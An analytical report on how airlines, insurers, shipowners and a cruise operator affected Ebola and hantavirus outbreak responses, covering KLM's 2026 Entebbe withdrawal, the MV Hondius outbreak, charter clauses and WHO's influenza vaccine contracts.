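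The role of reputation is harder to document, since an airline is unlikely to tell passengers that it fears bad publicity. Brussels Airlines had carried Thomas Eric Duncan from Liberia on the first part of his journey to the United States, where he later developed symptoms and died. Sciot said that the airline's image did not benefit at all from its decision to keep flying. In an NBC News survey that autumn, 58% of Americans wanted to ban all incoming flights from the West African countries with Ebola. On a day soon after Duncan's diagnosis, European travel and leisure shares fell by 1%, while the wider market fell by 0.6%. The difference is small, and it is weak evidence about any particular route.

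Korean Air's decision to end its flights to Kenya in August 2014 is perhaps the clearest sign that more than the local medical risk influenced airlines, since Kenya was not part of the epidemic. Geier linked the decision to worries about travellers from the affected countries flying into Kenya.

### How an entry rule made withdrawal rational for KLM

KLM's case is the most instructive because the airline did not dispute the medical assessment. Its problem began with a US decision on 18 May, the day after WHO advised against any restrictions on travel. An *Order* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended entry to the United States for foreign nationals who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. This was an additional health measure under the Regulations.

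The US rules were at first unclear about airline crews. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Prevention and Screening of Individuals with Travel Nexus to Republic of Uganda* (2026), a bulletin sent to carriers, listed exceptions for citizens, permanent residents, military personnel and some others, but did not mention crews. The agency also warned that it would pursue penalties against carriers that failed to comply. Three days later, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) restricted where recent visitors to the three countries could land, but expressly excluded crews. A further directive on 26 May settled the question by prohibiting crew members from entering the United States within 21 days of being in the DRC or Uganda, according to Brussels Airlines.

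KLM was particularly exposed because it changed crews at Entebbe, as ATCNews' *KLM cancels flights to Entebbe* (2026) reported. One crew flew the aircraft in and stayed behind while another flew it back to Amsterdam, so everyone who worked on the route spent time in Uganda.

The decision can be written as a simple comparison. Let *M* be what the airline normally earns from a flight after its ordinary costs, *H* the expected cost of a crew member catching Ebola, and *Q* the cost of the restrictions that the crew face afterwards. The flight is worth operating only if

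*M* > *H* + *Q*

WHO's assessment concerns *H*. KLM said Entebbe was not seen as an active risk zone, so it presumably put *H* close to zero. If *Q* is also zero, even a modestly profitable flight should go ahead. But once other countries bar the crew, *Q* may be larger than *M*, in which case the airline loses money by flying, however safe Uganda is.

Suppose, for illustration, that an airline flies to Uganda three times a week with 12 crew members per flight, and different people work each time. Over any 21 days, 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 people will have been in Uganda, and none of them can work on a flight to the United States. The airline has to find replacements for all of them at short notice.

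An airline can reduce the number of crew who are barred from the United States by keeping a small group of staff on the Entebbe route and using everyone else for flights to America. Brussels Airlines did something like this, making what it called significant adjustments to its crew schedules to keep flying to Entebbe, Kinshasa, New York and Washington. With 17 destinations in sub-Saharan Africa, it probably had more work than KLM for crews who could not enter the United States. KLM may have had too few spare staff, or may have decided that the route earned too little to justify the trouble.

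How many options KLM had depends on what Otema meant by isolation. Crew members who were only barred from entering the United States could still fly to Nairobi or Madrid, but those who had to isolate for 21 days could not fly anywhere. A separate Entebbe team would not solve that problem, because the airline would lose three weeks of every member's work after each trip. KLM's official notice referred only to other countries' travel and entry measures, and Parodi, who covered the cancellations for Reuters, reported nothing about isolation. Otema may have been loosely describing an entry ban, in which case KLM had more options than the remark suggests, though rearranging crews would still have been expensive.

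The precautions of 2014 would not have solved this. Flying crews out before nightfall lowers *H*, but the American rule applied to anyone who had been in Uganda, so a crew that left an hour after landing would probably still have been barred.

For the same reason, explaining the medical evidence again would not have brought KLM back, since KLM already accepted it. Somebody had to lower *Q*. The United States could have exempted crews from the entry ban, as it already had from its rule on airports, perhaps on condition that they stayed in an approved hotel and reported any symptoms. A government or an aid agency could also have paid KLM for the extra staff. The United States bore little of the burden of its ban, while Uganda lost a connection to Europe. Under the Regulations, the United States would be asked to justify the ban, but nobody had to justify its effect on flights between Uganda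 and the Netherlands.

### The case for the airlines

Ferrell and Agarwal are rather hard on the airlines, writing that they have no moral stake in serving a country during an epidemic unless it suits their business. Royal Air Maroc is a counterexample, since it kept flying at a loss, and one of its executives said profitability was not the point. But state ownership may have made that loss easier to bear, and it would be unreasonable to expect every private company to do the same.

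An airline also has responsibilities to its employees. It has to consider a cabin attendant's fear even when the average risk is low, and it would have to answer to the family if that attendant fell ill. Justin Forsyth, who ran Save the Children in Britain and badly wanted the flights to resume, acknowledged the staff's concerns and said that going to work in one of these countries was a big decision for anybody.

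The airlines had not promised to keep flying, and the International Health Regulations did not require them to. Airlines close unprofitable routes every year, and they are not failing at their basic purpose when they do, as a hospital would be if it turned away Ebola patients.

Continuing to fly can also be expensive for reasons that have little to do with the disease. On 20 May 2026 an Air France flight from Paris to Detroit had to divert to Montreal because a passenger from the DRC had boarded in error. A business aircraft had permission to land in Houston, but controllers turned it back more than halfway there because customs staff were busy with commercial airlines. It returned to the Bahamas and later flew to Washington for screening, according to NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association. An airline seeing such cases may reasonably conclude that the rules are too unpredictable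 to plan around.

These reasons justify each airline's decision better than they justify the overall result. The flights had value for the affected countries, and for everyone who wanted the epidemic to end, that ticket sales did not reflect. Forsyth thought governments should respond by bringing the airlines together or by paying for an air bridge themselves. That seems right, because if the public benefits from a flight that loses money, it is fairer for the public to pay for it than to rely on whichever airline feels the strongest sense of duty.

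### What the lost flights did to the response

In 2014 aid workers travelled mostly on commercial flights, so the suspensions affected them too. Mayer reported that by October key workers were on waiting lists or making long journeys with several stops. Travellers from Europe to Monrovia or Freetown had to fly with Brussels Airlines, Royal Air Maroc or the military. Alassan Senghore, the Red Cross federation's Africa director, said in September that the federation could not get staff into or out of the affected countries and had resorted to driving, which was slow and costly. Christopher Stokes of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the loss of flights had slowed the relief effort, making Ebola more likely to spread.

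These accounts come from people who were running the response, and they agree with one another, but we can't tell from them how many infections the missing flights caused. Governments had closed land borders at the same time, and Senegal had closed Dakar's airport even to UN flights before it announced a humanitarian corridor. Senghore's complaint that conditions were hampering the work was partly about closed borders. Ferrell and Agarwal go much further and suggest that without the two remaining airlines, the flight bans could have turned Ebola into a worldwide pandemic. They offer no estimate to support this, and it seems unlikely for a disease that spreads only through close contact with people who are already ill.

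The loss of flights hurt the wider economy as well as the response. Liberia's finance minister said investors could not get into the country. Carlos Lopes, who headed the UN Economic Commission for Africa, said mining and farming companies could not bring in staff or plan projects.

The government orders of 2026 did less harm to medical teams because they allowed humanitarian and medical flights to Bunia to continue with approval. An airline that cancels a route can't keep seats only for doctors. But the exemptions did not help local people. Some residents of Bunia said that the closure had cut them off from critical supplies, according to The Citizen's *Congo re-opens airport at centre of Ebola outbreak* (2026). allAfrica's *Les autorités suspendent à nouveau les vols commerciaux face à Ebola* (2026) reported that one family had planned to take a sick mother to Beni for treatment and learned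 at the airport that their flight was not going.

Travel restrictions can also affect how much a government and WHO learn about an outbreak. In May 2026 Ugandan officials traced one Ebola case because a pilot contacted the health ministry. On 10 May the pilot had flown a Congolese woman on a chartered aircraft from Arua, in northern Uganda, to Entebbe for medical care. She had already been treated and gone home when the pilot contacted the ministry, and a sample then tested positive. The Regulations' reporting duties for international voyages did not cover this domestic flight, so the pilot's report was voluntary. WHO had warned on 17 May that restrictions push people towards informal border crossings. Travellers on those routes have no pilot who could alert the ministry.

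Travel restrictions may also make governments less willing to report outbreaks. Diana Atwine, the senior official at Uganda's health ministry, complained in June that blanket restrictions undermined confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly, according to AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). By then Uganda had confirmed and reported 19 cases, nearly all of them in Congolese nationals, and the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had barred travellers from Uganda.

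### When did the flights return?

Service recovered slowly after the West African epidemic. In 2015, the week after Liberia was declared free of Ebola, Brussels Airlines, which had kept flying to the region throughout the epidemic, increased its flights to Monrovia and Freetown from two to four a week. Its crews also began staying overnight in Liberia again, after about a year. The airline added the Freetown flights without waiting for the official end of the outbreak in Sierra Leone, which still had cases.

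Bunia's airport reopened on 2 June 2026 after being closed for ten days, with temperature checks before boarding and on arrival. The government suspended commercial flights again the following weekend. This puzzled travellers, because the airport was already doing the health checks the government had required for reopening. Airport staff attributed the decision to orders from higher authorities and had no date for the next reopening.

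KLM's two weeks would have ended in mid-June. Uganda Civil Aviation Authority's *Uganda’s Health Ministry Reassures Airlines of Robust Mitigation Measures* (2026) recounts that on 12 June Uganda's health minister met the airlines that served Entebbe and described the country's surveillance and isolation measures. This may have helped with airlines that were nervous about Entebbe itself, but it could do little about KLM's stated reason for leaving, which depended on governments that were not at the meeting.

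Those governments were slow to ease their measures. Uganda declared itself free of Ebola on 28 July, 42 days after its last patient left hospital (Muhumuza, 2026, *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak*). The United Arab Emirates eased its entry measures for Ugandans only on 26 September (Etukuri, 2026, *UAE eases Ebola-related entry measures for Uganda*). On 11 October the CDC renewed its order for another 30 days, and its public description of the order still named Uganda. An airline that flew to Entebbe that autumn may therefore have had to plan around its crews' movements more than two months after Uganda's outbreak ended.

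## How do insurers, contracts and ship operators affect an outbreak response?

Even when flights are available, aid workers reach an outbreak only if their employers agree to send them, and employers want to know beforehand how a sick employee would get home. Usually an insurer pays for a medical evacuation, but in West Africa in 2014 the main providers stopped offering this to anyone with Ebola symptoms. At sea, contracts determine whether a shipowner may refuse to enter an infected port.

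### Medical evacuation in 2014

Insurance Journal's *Ebola Tests Insurers’ Medical Evacuation Services As Airlines Cut Flights* reported in October 2014 that two leading firms had ruled out evacuating patients with symptoms: International SOS, which runs clinics and emergency assistance for member companies, and the insurer Allianz Worldwide Care. An Allianz spokeswoman said no insurer or air ambulance could do it, although several foreign health workers had already flown home for treatment. Allianz could only suggest that clients ask their embassies about military flights.

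The main obstacle to evacuating Ebola patients from West Africa was finding a flight, not paying for it. Specialists put the cost of an evacuation at £45,000 to £65,000 or more. If a charity sent 50 people and 2% of them needed to be flown out, it would need one flight, or £1,300 per employee at the higher figure. A large charity could pay that without insurance, but it still needed an operator willing to fly. Allianz said its air ambulance partners were not carrying suspected or confirmed Ebola patients because the flights were too complex. Some patients were too ill to move, and some countries reportedly refused to let air ambulances land to refuel. Those refusals were government measures, but nobody had to justify Allianz's own decision to WHO, and the same was true of an airline's.

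Some employers went ahead despite the loss of evacuation. Save the Children was about to run a treatment centre in Sierra Leone with scores of staff. Its spokesman said that they had medical insurance, but that the charity could not guarantee evacuation and would assess each case. A mining company, or a hospital lending a few nurses, might well decide to keep its staff at home even if every border were open. It owes them a duty of care, might face a claim from a bereaved family, and has less reason than a relief charity to accept the risk.

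A policy's wording can also remove cover. Insurance Journal noted that the evacuation option may not apply in an epidemic. The effect of such an exclusion depends on what triggers it. If a policy excludes any country where WHO has declared an emergency, a declaration meant to bring in help would remove cover for people who might go there to help. An insurer could avoid this by exempting anyone who travels to work on the response from the exclusion.

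If travel insurance cover depends on advice from the traveller's own government, WHO's view makes no difference to it. British travel policies commonly exclude trips taken against government advice. When the British government advised against all non-essential travel abroad in March 2020, people who went anyway risked being uninsured, even in places with few cases of COVID-19.

### WHO's advice in disputes with passengers

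A non-binding recommendation can still affect a court case, because contracts and statutes often include a test of whether a company behaved reasonably. *Ebola causing a headache for airlines, October 2014* (2014), a briefing for airlines by the law firm HFW, covers several disputes in which such a recommendation might matter.

In August 2014 WHO recommended that Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria screen departing travellers, and that nobody with an illness consistent with Ebola travel except on a medical evacuation. Most airlines' conditions of carriage allow them to refuse a passenger to comply with government regulations or to protect others on board. Under EU Regulation 261/2004, which sets out air passengers' rights, someone denied boarding on reasonable health grounds cannot claim the usual remedies. An airline that turned away a feverish passenger in Monrovia could cite WHO's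 recommendation as evidence that its grounds were reasonable.

This defence might not always work. HFW warned that US disability law (the Air Carrier Access Act) and anti-discrimination rules elsewhere may require more than a reasonable belief that someone is infectious. The early symptoms of Ebola also resemble those of flu, so check-in staff would often have little evidence to judge by.

When an airline cancels a flight, the EU regulation entitles passengers to a refund or another route, plus care while they wait. The airline must also pay compensation unless the cancellation resulted from "extraordinary circumstances", and HFW thought that Ebola cancellations would probably qualify. A passenger could reply that the airline had chosen to stop flying, since WHO had advised against travel restrictions. The airline might then argue that its crew would not fly or that a country would not let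 the aircraft land.

HFW added that an airline's liability for a cancellation may be limited if a government caused it. An airline facing claims therefore has a reason to attribute a suspension to the government. Even a successful claim does not reopen the route, because the passenger receives only money.

HFW's briefing also covered passengers who catch Ebola on board. Under the Montreal Convention, which governs most international flights, a passenger can claim for an injury only if an "accident" caused it. Many courts define an accident as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. HFW doubted that catching a virus from another passenger would count, but thought that failing to isolate someone who was visibly ill might. It compared this with a case against Olympic Airways, in which an asthmatic passenger died after the crew refused to move him away from cigarette smoke.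 WHO's guidance on handling sick passengers could help a court decide what a careful crew would have done.

The practical effect of all this was probably small. HFW observed that major claims had failed to materialise after SARS and swine flu.

### When a shipowner may refuse a port

West African ports stayed open during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, but shipping companies might not have used them. The cargo shipping group Star Bulk told investors that its vessels might be unable to call in affected areas if Ebola endangered their crews, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News.

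At least one marine insurer encouraged shipowners to keep trading. London P&I Club's *West Africa* (2014) told the club's members (shipowners who insure one another against liabilities) that they had an important role in helping ensure there was no ban on travel or trade, as WHO had recommended. The club thus passed WHO's position directly to private firms, though it did not order anyone to sail.

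Whether a shipowner can refuse to send a ship to a port depends largely on the charter, the contract under which a customer hires the ship. Under a time charter, the customer hires the ship and its crew for a period, and the owner must normally send the ship where the customer orders. Steamship Mutual's *Ebola Risk Alert* (2014) reported that owners and charterers had begun to draft clauses allowing an owner to stay out of ports in an "Ebola area", but that the industry had no standard wording.

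BIMCO, a shipping association that publishes model contracts, later supplied one. BIMCO's *Infectious or Contagious Diseases Clause for Time Charter Parties 2022* (2022) replaced a 2015 version after the COVID-19 pandemic. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner must take reasonable and available precautions, such as giving the crew protective equipment and keeping visitors off the ship.
2. The owner may refuse to go to a place, or may leave it, if "in the Owners' reasonable judgement" the disease poses a high risk to people on board that precautions cannot prevent.
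3. The owner must send the charterer a written notice with supporting evidence, and ask for new orders.
4. The charterer chooses another destination and keeps paying for the ship while it waits.

The clause does not mention WHO, but WHO's advice can be evidence of whether the owner's judgement was reasonable. BIMCO's guidance relies on an English case, *The Triton Lark* (2011), in which the judge held that such a decision must be made in good faith and be objectively reasonable. The owner should find out how severe the outbreak is, whether it endangers the crew and whether precautions would protect them. BIMCO suggests asking local authorities and port agents or following the media. A refusal made after too few enquiries can still stand if full enquiries would have justified it.

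Suppose this clause had been in force in October 2014, and a shipowner had refused a charterer's order to sail to Freetown. The charterer could point out that WHO opposed trade restrictions, that Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, and that the crew could stay on board and keep dockworkers out of their quarters. An arbitrator would probably give this considerable weight. But the owner could answer that a sailor who fell ill for any reason might find no hospital bed, and that a sailor with Ebola symptoms would have no evacuation flight. The insurers' withdrawal would then help justify the owner's refusal.

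An older clause gave shipowners more grounds to refuse a port. BIMCO's *Infectious or Contagious Diseases Clause for Voyage Charter Parties 2015* (2015), which the association no longer recommends, covered the hire of a ship for a single voyage. It let the owner avoid any port that became an "Affected Area", which included places where the ship risked only quarantine or other restrictions. An owner could therefore have refused to call at Freetown because the next port might detain the ship, even if the crew was in no danger. KLM cancelled its Entebbe flights in 2026 for a similar reason.

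Under the 2022 clause, if a port detains the ship or turns it away, the charterer keeps paying for it and covers the owner's direct losses, unless the owner or the ship's earlier activity caused the delay. This gives the owner much less reason to refuse the voyage. BIMCO said it wanted the contract to continue, partly to avoid further disruption to supply chains.

The clause also requires a private company to give evidence for its decision, which the Regulations do not. But the shipowner has to give that evidence only to the charterer. If both would rather avoid the port, they can agree on another without explaining why to the country expecting the cargo. A cruise company that plans its own voyages may have no charterer to persuade.

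### What happened on the MV *Hondius*

The Dutch company Oceanwide Expeditions operates the MV *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged expedition ship. The ship left Ushuaia in southern Argentina on 1 April 2026 for Cabo Verde, calling at remote South Atlantic islands. Someone on board was probably already carrying Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, though they usually catch it from rodents. *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* (van den Berg, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 cases and three deaths by July, all among people who had been on the ship.

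| Date in 2026 | The operator | Governments and WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 April | A Dutch passenger dies; the captain tells the others on board | Nobody tests for an infection |
| 22–24 April | The ship calls at St Helena, where the man's body and his widow leave it | St Helena does not yet know of an outbreak |
| 27 April | The company learns that the widow has died; a British passenger leaves the ship at Ascension Island, seriously ill | Doctors look for the cause of his illness |
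| 2 May | A German passenger dies on board | A South African laboratory finds hantavirus; the UK notifies WHO |
| 3–6 May | The ship waits off Praia, Cabo Verde | The Netherlands arranges evacuation flights; Cabo Verde has to approve the transfer |
| 10 May | The ship reaches Tenerife | Spain begins disembarkation, with guidance from WHO |

### What the operator knew and when

Imray (2026), in *How a deadly hantavirus outbreak unfolded on a cruise ship for weeks*, counted 21 days between the first death and the first positive test. The company knew of one unexplained death for the first 16 of those days, and of two deaths and a seriously ill third passenger for the last five.

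After a video of the captain's announcement circulated, Oceanwide Expeditions defended its handling of the first death. Its *Statement regarding circulating video of 12 April 2026 onboard announcement* (2026) said that the ship's doctor had found no evidence of contagion, that the case seemed isolated and that the company had followed the rules for reporting a death at sea. The doctor's finding is understandable, since the early symptoms of hantavirus resemble those of many other illnesses and ships rarely carry a test for it. But the doctor did not know why the man had died, so the lack of evidence was not a strong reason to rule out an infection. *Hantavirus aboard MV Hondius*, an editorial in the journal *Global Biosecurity*, says that the captain reported the death as non-infectious and that many passengers allegedly went to comfort the widow, who became the second confirmed case.

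The MV Hondius kept its schedule. At Tristan da Cunha, ten residents boarded and two stayed overnight. At St Helena, more than 30 people left the ship, and two who later proved to have hantavirus went ashore with early symptoms. The island requires ships to send a health declaration before they arrive, but crews can report only what they have recognised. The local government learned of the illness after the ship had gone, according to St Helena Government's *Suspected hantavirus on MV Hondius* (2026).

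The company's view changed on 27 April, when its medical team asked for tests on the British passenger. The company also started its emergency plan, but introduced isolation measures only after a laboratory had confirmed hantavirus. By then it was probably better placed than any single government to see the pattern, because it knew of all three patients. One had died at sea, another had died in Johannesburg, and the third was leaving the ship at a British territory.

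The *Global Biosecurity* editorial proposed requiring ships to report any cluster of two or more severe respiratory illnesses or unexplained deaths. This would probably have required a report by 27 April, five days before the UK notified WHO. The rule would not have applied 16 days earlier, on 11 April, because a single death is not a cluster. To detect the outbreak then, someone would have had to treat one unexplained death as a possible infection and take a sample.

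### How the news reached WHO

An email between colleagues led to the diagnosis. On 1 May, a public holiday, a disease consultant for Britain's overseas territories wrote to Lucille Blumberg, an infectious disease specialist at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, and asked her to follow up on the patient from Ascension. Blumberg's team ruled out the more likely causes, considered where the ship had come from, and had a positive result the next afternoon, according to Associated Press' *How South African scientists identified hantavirus on a cruise ship* (2026). eNCA's *'Oh, gosh'* reports that she told AFP this "personal contact" had started it all off. The consultant's job was to monitor disease in those territories, so the contact was not pure luck, but nothing in the Regulations required the email.

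Governments then reported the outbreak quickly. On 2 May the UK notified WHO under the Regulations, and the Netherlands used the European Union's early warning system, according to a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Andes Hantavirus Outbreak on a Cruise Ship, 2026* (2026). The ship's private operator, Oceanwide Expeditions, depended on WHO to find out what had infected its passengers. Its *Press update* (2026) of 4 May said the company had learned "via the WHO" that the widow, too, had tested positive.

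It is unclear when the company received the first result. The company said the British passenger's case was confirmed on 4 May, two days after the laboratory's finding. It may have confused his test with the widow's. If not, people on board spent up to two more days without full isolation measures while governments and WHO already knew the diagnosis.

The company also held the information that contact tracers needed most. Governments shared passenger and crew lists through their National IHR Focal Points, but the names had to come from the operator, whose lists were imperfect. eNCA's *30 passengers left hantavirus ship in Saint Helena* (2026) reported the company's count of 30, which included the dead man, but van den Berg and colleagues later put the number at 32. According to Travel Weekly, the company acknowledged a discrepancy in its passenger numbers and said that two people had joined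 unplanned at Tristan da Cunha. Two missing names matter because each person may need 42 days of monitoring. In *Expedition cruises, island hopping, and zoonotic risk* (2026), Ortiz-Prado, Cadena and colleagues argued for passenger and excursion records that outsiders can audit.

A company can sometimes warn people faster than governments can, because it has its customers' contact details. WHO said its notice to 12 countries whose nationals had left the ship at St Helena led to the detection of a Swiss passenger's infection in Zurich, but the *New England Journal* letter said the man went to hospital after the ship operator notified him. Both warnings may have helped. Oceanwide said it had contacted everyone on that part of the voyage.

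### WHO and the company

WHO dealt with Oceanwide directly. WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship put the world’s health* (2026) says the organization "engaged with the shipping company" to facilitate two medical evacuation flights from Cabo Verde to the Netherlands. A WHO health officer also boarded the ship off Praia, where experts assessed everyone and confined passengers to their cabins. The company's chief executive later said that WHO experts, the Dutch public health institute and local authorities had guided the evacuations and quarantine.

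This contact was practical, and governments still made the main decisions. The Netherlands coordinated the response because the ship flew the Dutch flag, and it agreed to lead the evacuation. According to Oceanwide Expeditions' *m/v Hondius* (2026), the company still had no permission to bring anyone ashore on the night of 3 May, after Cabo Verdean health officials had visited the ship. Neither WHO nor the operator could override this, and the sick left the ship three days later.

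The next port was also uncertain. WHO said on 5 May that the ship would go to the Canary Islands, but Spain's health ministry responded that the destination was still undecided (Fourcade and Gale, 2026, *Cruise Ship Hantavirus Outbreak Points to Virus Spreading Among Humans*). Spain then agreed to take the ship. The Regulations generally prohibit turning ships away, except from ports that are not equipped to deal with the disease. According to Ortiz-Prado and colleagues, one of the two main weaknesses that the outbreak exposed was the lack of binding pre-voyage agreements on port access and evacuation.

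WHO's formal guidance still went mainly to governments. In an outbreak notice on 8 May, WHO (2026) reported that it had shared its instructions for managing hantavirus on board through a secure website for National IHR Focal Points. It advised states to continue contact tracing and not to restrict travel or trade. It also told people on the ship to wash their hands often and watch for symptoms, but the notice included no separate instructions for the operator.

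### Would this have worked with an unwilling operator?

The *Hondius* outbreak shows that WHO can work directly with a company during an outbreak without any special legal power. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the company resisted. Oceanwide had good reasons to cooperate by May, because its ship's doctor and a guide were seriously ill and it could not land anyone without governments' help. The delay came earlier, when the company did not recognise the danger, and there is no evidence that it was hiding an outbreak.

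The illness would also have been hard to conceal for long, because the British passenger was in intensive care in Johannesburg and his doctors would have looked for the cause whatever the company did. A firm can keep a problem private for much longer if the harm does not reach an outside hospital.

The flag state, the Netherlands, was also unusually helpful. It had citizens among the dead and the sick, specialist hospitals, and the means to send aircraft and doctors. Many ships fly the flag of a country that has little connection to their owner and could offer much less. If Oceanwide had refused to hand over its passenger list and its flag state had done nothing, WHO could not have ordered the company to comply and would have had to ask Cabo Verde or Spain to use their own laws once the ship arrived.

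## How have WHO and aviation bodies tried to bring firms in?

WHO has no authority over companies, so since the 2014 Ebola epidemic international bodies have appealed to them, used the aviation sector's own rules, signed contracts with manufacturers, and paid for flights when airlines withdrew. Only the contracts legally bind a company to WHO, and companies sign them to get something that WHO's network supplies.

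### Persuasion: the task force of 2014

WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency on 8 August 2014. Five days later it held a closed first meeting of a task force with the travel industry, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO sets up Ebola task force with global airline and travel sector* (2014). The other members were two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the World Tourism Organization, and three trade bodies representing airlines, airports and the tourism industry. The task force was meant to monitor the situation, keep the industry and travellers informed, and coordinate the sector's response.

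None of these members could commit an airline to a route. IATA represents airlines, but each airline sets its own schedule. The task force also mainly offered information about the disease, but the airlines lacked willing crews and stopover points. A month after the first meeting, Roby reported that many airlines had cut services despite WHO's appeals.

The task force may still have discouraged some airlines from leaving, since nobody knows what they would have done without it. WHO's direct request to Brussels Airlines is probably the best evidence that persuasion worked, though that airline had other reasons to keep flying.

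### What the reviews recommended

Several panels later reviewed the Ebola response. Herten-Crabb and Moon (2017), in *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, compared what five of them recommended on travel. WHO's interim assessment panel and a UN high-level panel proposed only that WHO look for ways to deter governments from imposing excessive restrictions. The other three also considered companies:

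- A panel from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine wanted WHO to develop frameworks for cooperation across the industry.
- A commission of the US National Academy of Medicine wanted WHO to improve cooperation among travel and transport organisations by the end of 2016.
- The committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations wanted a new task force to help keep essential travel going. It also asked governments to ensure that airlines complied with WHO's recommendations.

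The last proposal went furthest, but it relied on governments to control the airlines. The committee's enforcement plan also applied only to governments. A state with an unwarranted restriction would have two weeks to reverse it, after which WHO would publish a summary and take the matter to its governing bodies. WHO would need no new legal power to publish a similar list of airline suspensions. This might embarrass an airline that had suspended flights too hastily, but it would have little effect on one whose crews refused to fly.

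In May 2017, after the National Academy's deadline had passed, Herten-Crabb and Moon still found no single channel or framework connecting everyone involved. WHO also had little information about companies' decisions. At the height of the epidemic, it had recorded 570 reports or rumours of travel measures in 69 countries without Ebola. It judged that 470 did not interfere with travel, investigated the other 100, and found that 41 of those did. WHO gathered this information from online searches and from states, many of which did not report. Airports and tourism bodies had monthly figures, but nobody combined and published them in real time, and companies rarely explained their decisions publicly. A task force would therefore have struggled to tell which routes were about to close.

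### Aviation rules

ICAO sets international standards for civil aviation in annexes to a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. The standards bind its 193 member states, although a state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. States then apply them to the airlines that they license:

ICAO → national aviation authority → airline

ICAO standards, like WHO's advice, therefore reach companies only through governments. But an aviation authority regularly inspects its airlines and can suspend their permission to operate, while a health ministry rarely has that kind of power over an airline.

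Annex 9 covers border formalities, including public health. IATA cites paragraph 8.15 of the annex and Article 28(4) of the Regulations as requiring pilots to report suspected cases to air traffic control. Airlines can include this duty in manuals and crew training, so aviation rules work fairly well for getting information from an aircraft to the authorities.

ICAO also works with WHO and national authorities through CAPSCA, the Collaborative Arrangement for the Prevention and Management of Public Health Events in Civil Aviation. ICAO responded quickly to the 2026 Ebola emergency. Its statement of 20 May, *Ebola Virus Disease (Bundibugyo)* (2026), repeated WHO's advice against travel restrictions and said that air travel could continue safely, before WHO had issued its temporary recommendations. ICAO sent its formal letter to states on 1 June, three days after KLM cancelled its flights to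 Entebbe. WHO replaced the recommendations in August, and ICAO published a summary two days later. These communications helped aviation authorities understand WHO's advice but did not make it binding on airlines.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed companies more directly. Its bulletin of 12 June, *Ebola Virus Disease (EVD)* (2026), contains recommendations for airlines and airports as well as national authorities. It advises airlines flying to or from affected areas to update their risk assessments, carry protective kits, brief crews before flights, and keep accurate contact details for passengers. Some items use the word "must", but every page carries a notice that the recommendations are not mandatory. EASA had decided that the danger did not justify a binding Safety Directive.

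The bulletin might still have influenced airlines, because EASA asked national authorities to make sure operators took it into account and to consider it in their own oversight. An airline that ignored it might have had to explain itself to the regulator that controls its licence. WHO's advice does not usually come with this kind of pressure.

However, the recommendations concern how to fly safely. EASA noted that WHO and others advised against suspending flights, but it did not ask any airline to keep a route open. A binding directive probably would not have kept routes open either, because an airline can comply with a safety rule by not flying.

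### IATA's guidance and the dispute over passenger data

In its guidance note of 27 May 2026, IATA supported WHO's position, arguing that suspending flights would cut off medical staff and equipment, push travellers onto unmonitored routes, and harm the affected economies without any proven benefit in controlling the disease. It encouraged airlines to keep flying but stated that primary responsibility for measures against a health emergency rests with states and "not with airlines".

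The guidance set no minimum level of service and no penalty for airlines that withdrew. KLM withdrew from Entebbe two days later. IATA had urged governments to follow WHO's guidance and avoid inconsistent national measures. That was the right request for KLM's problem, but IATA had no power over the governments concerned.

IATA was less willing to accept new demands for passenger data. A government that wants to identify everyone arriving from an outbreak area might ask airlines for their passenger name records, the files created when people book. IATA objected mainly that these records often do not show where a journey began. If someone buys one ticket from Kinshasa to Brussels and another, on a different airline, from Brussels to New York, the second airline's record shows a passenger from Brussels. A bulk search would therefore miss some of the people it was meant to find, including anyone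 who booked this way to avoid detection.

IATA also objected on legal grounds. It said that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits airlines from sending these records to a non-EU government without a specific agreement, and that national laws that permit disclosure usually limit it to particular cases.

These objections are fairly convincing when a government wants data on every passenger, but much less so when it wants to trace the people who sat near a confirmed case. The airline on that flight knows who was on board, even if it does not know where they began their journeys. The legal objection also seems too broad, because the EU regulation allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest, and its preamble gives contact tracing for contagious diseases as an example.

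IATA supported sharing data about specific cases. It recommended WHO's standard passenger locator card and asked governments to exchange information through their National IHR Focal Points. For a suspected case, it told crews to collect forms from everyone in the same row and in the two rows in front and behind. On an aircraft with six seats per row, that is up to 29 people. Once a laboratory confirms the case, EASA's guidance limits passenger tracing to the immediately surrounding seats, or about eight people, plus anyone who had direct contact. Airlines could provide this much data without rebuilding their booking systems. EASA asked them to be ready to hand over passenger lists quickly and urged governments to bring back the electronic locator forms they had used during COVID-19.

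### Contracts for influenza vaccines

WHO has stronger legal arrangements with companies that make influenza vaccines. These companies rely on the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of public laboratories that collects flu viruses and develops versions suitable for making vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu from the network because it feared companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO's member states responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, under which countries share viruses that could cause a pandemic and companies that receive them promise benefits in return.

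WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes the process:

1. A laboratory in the network sends virus material to a company, with a notice that the company must sign a contract with WHO in exchange for using it.
2. WHO records the transfer in a public online system.
3. The company chooses its commitments from a list and signs a legally binding contract.
4. If an influenza pandemic begins, WHO receives the products that the company has promised.

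The model contract that WHO published in 2011 requires makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production to WHO as they produce it
- reserve at least 10% of that production for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
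- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences without royalties

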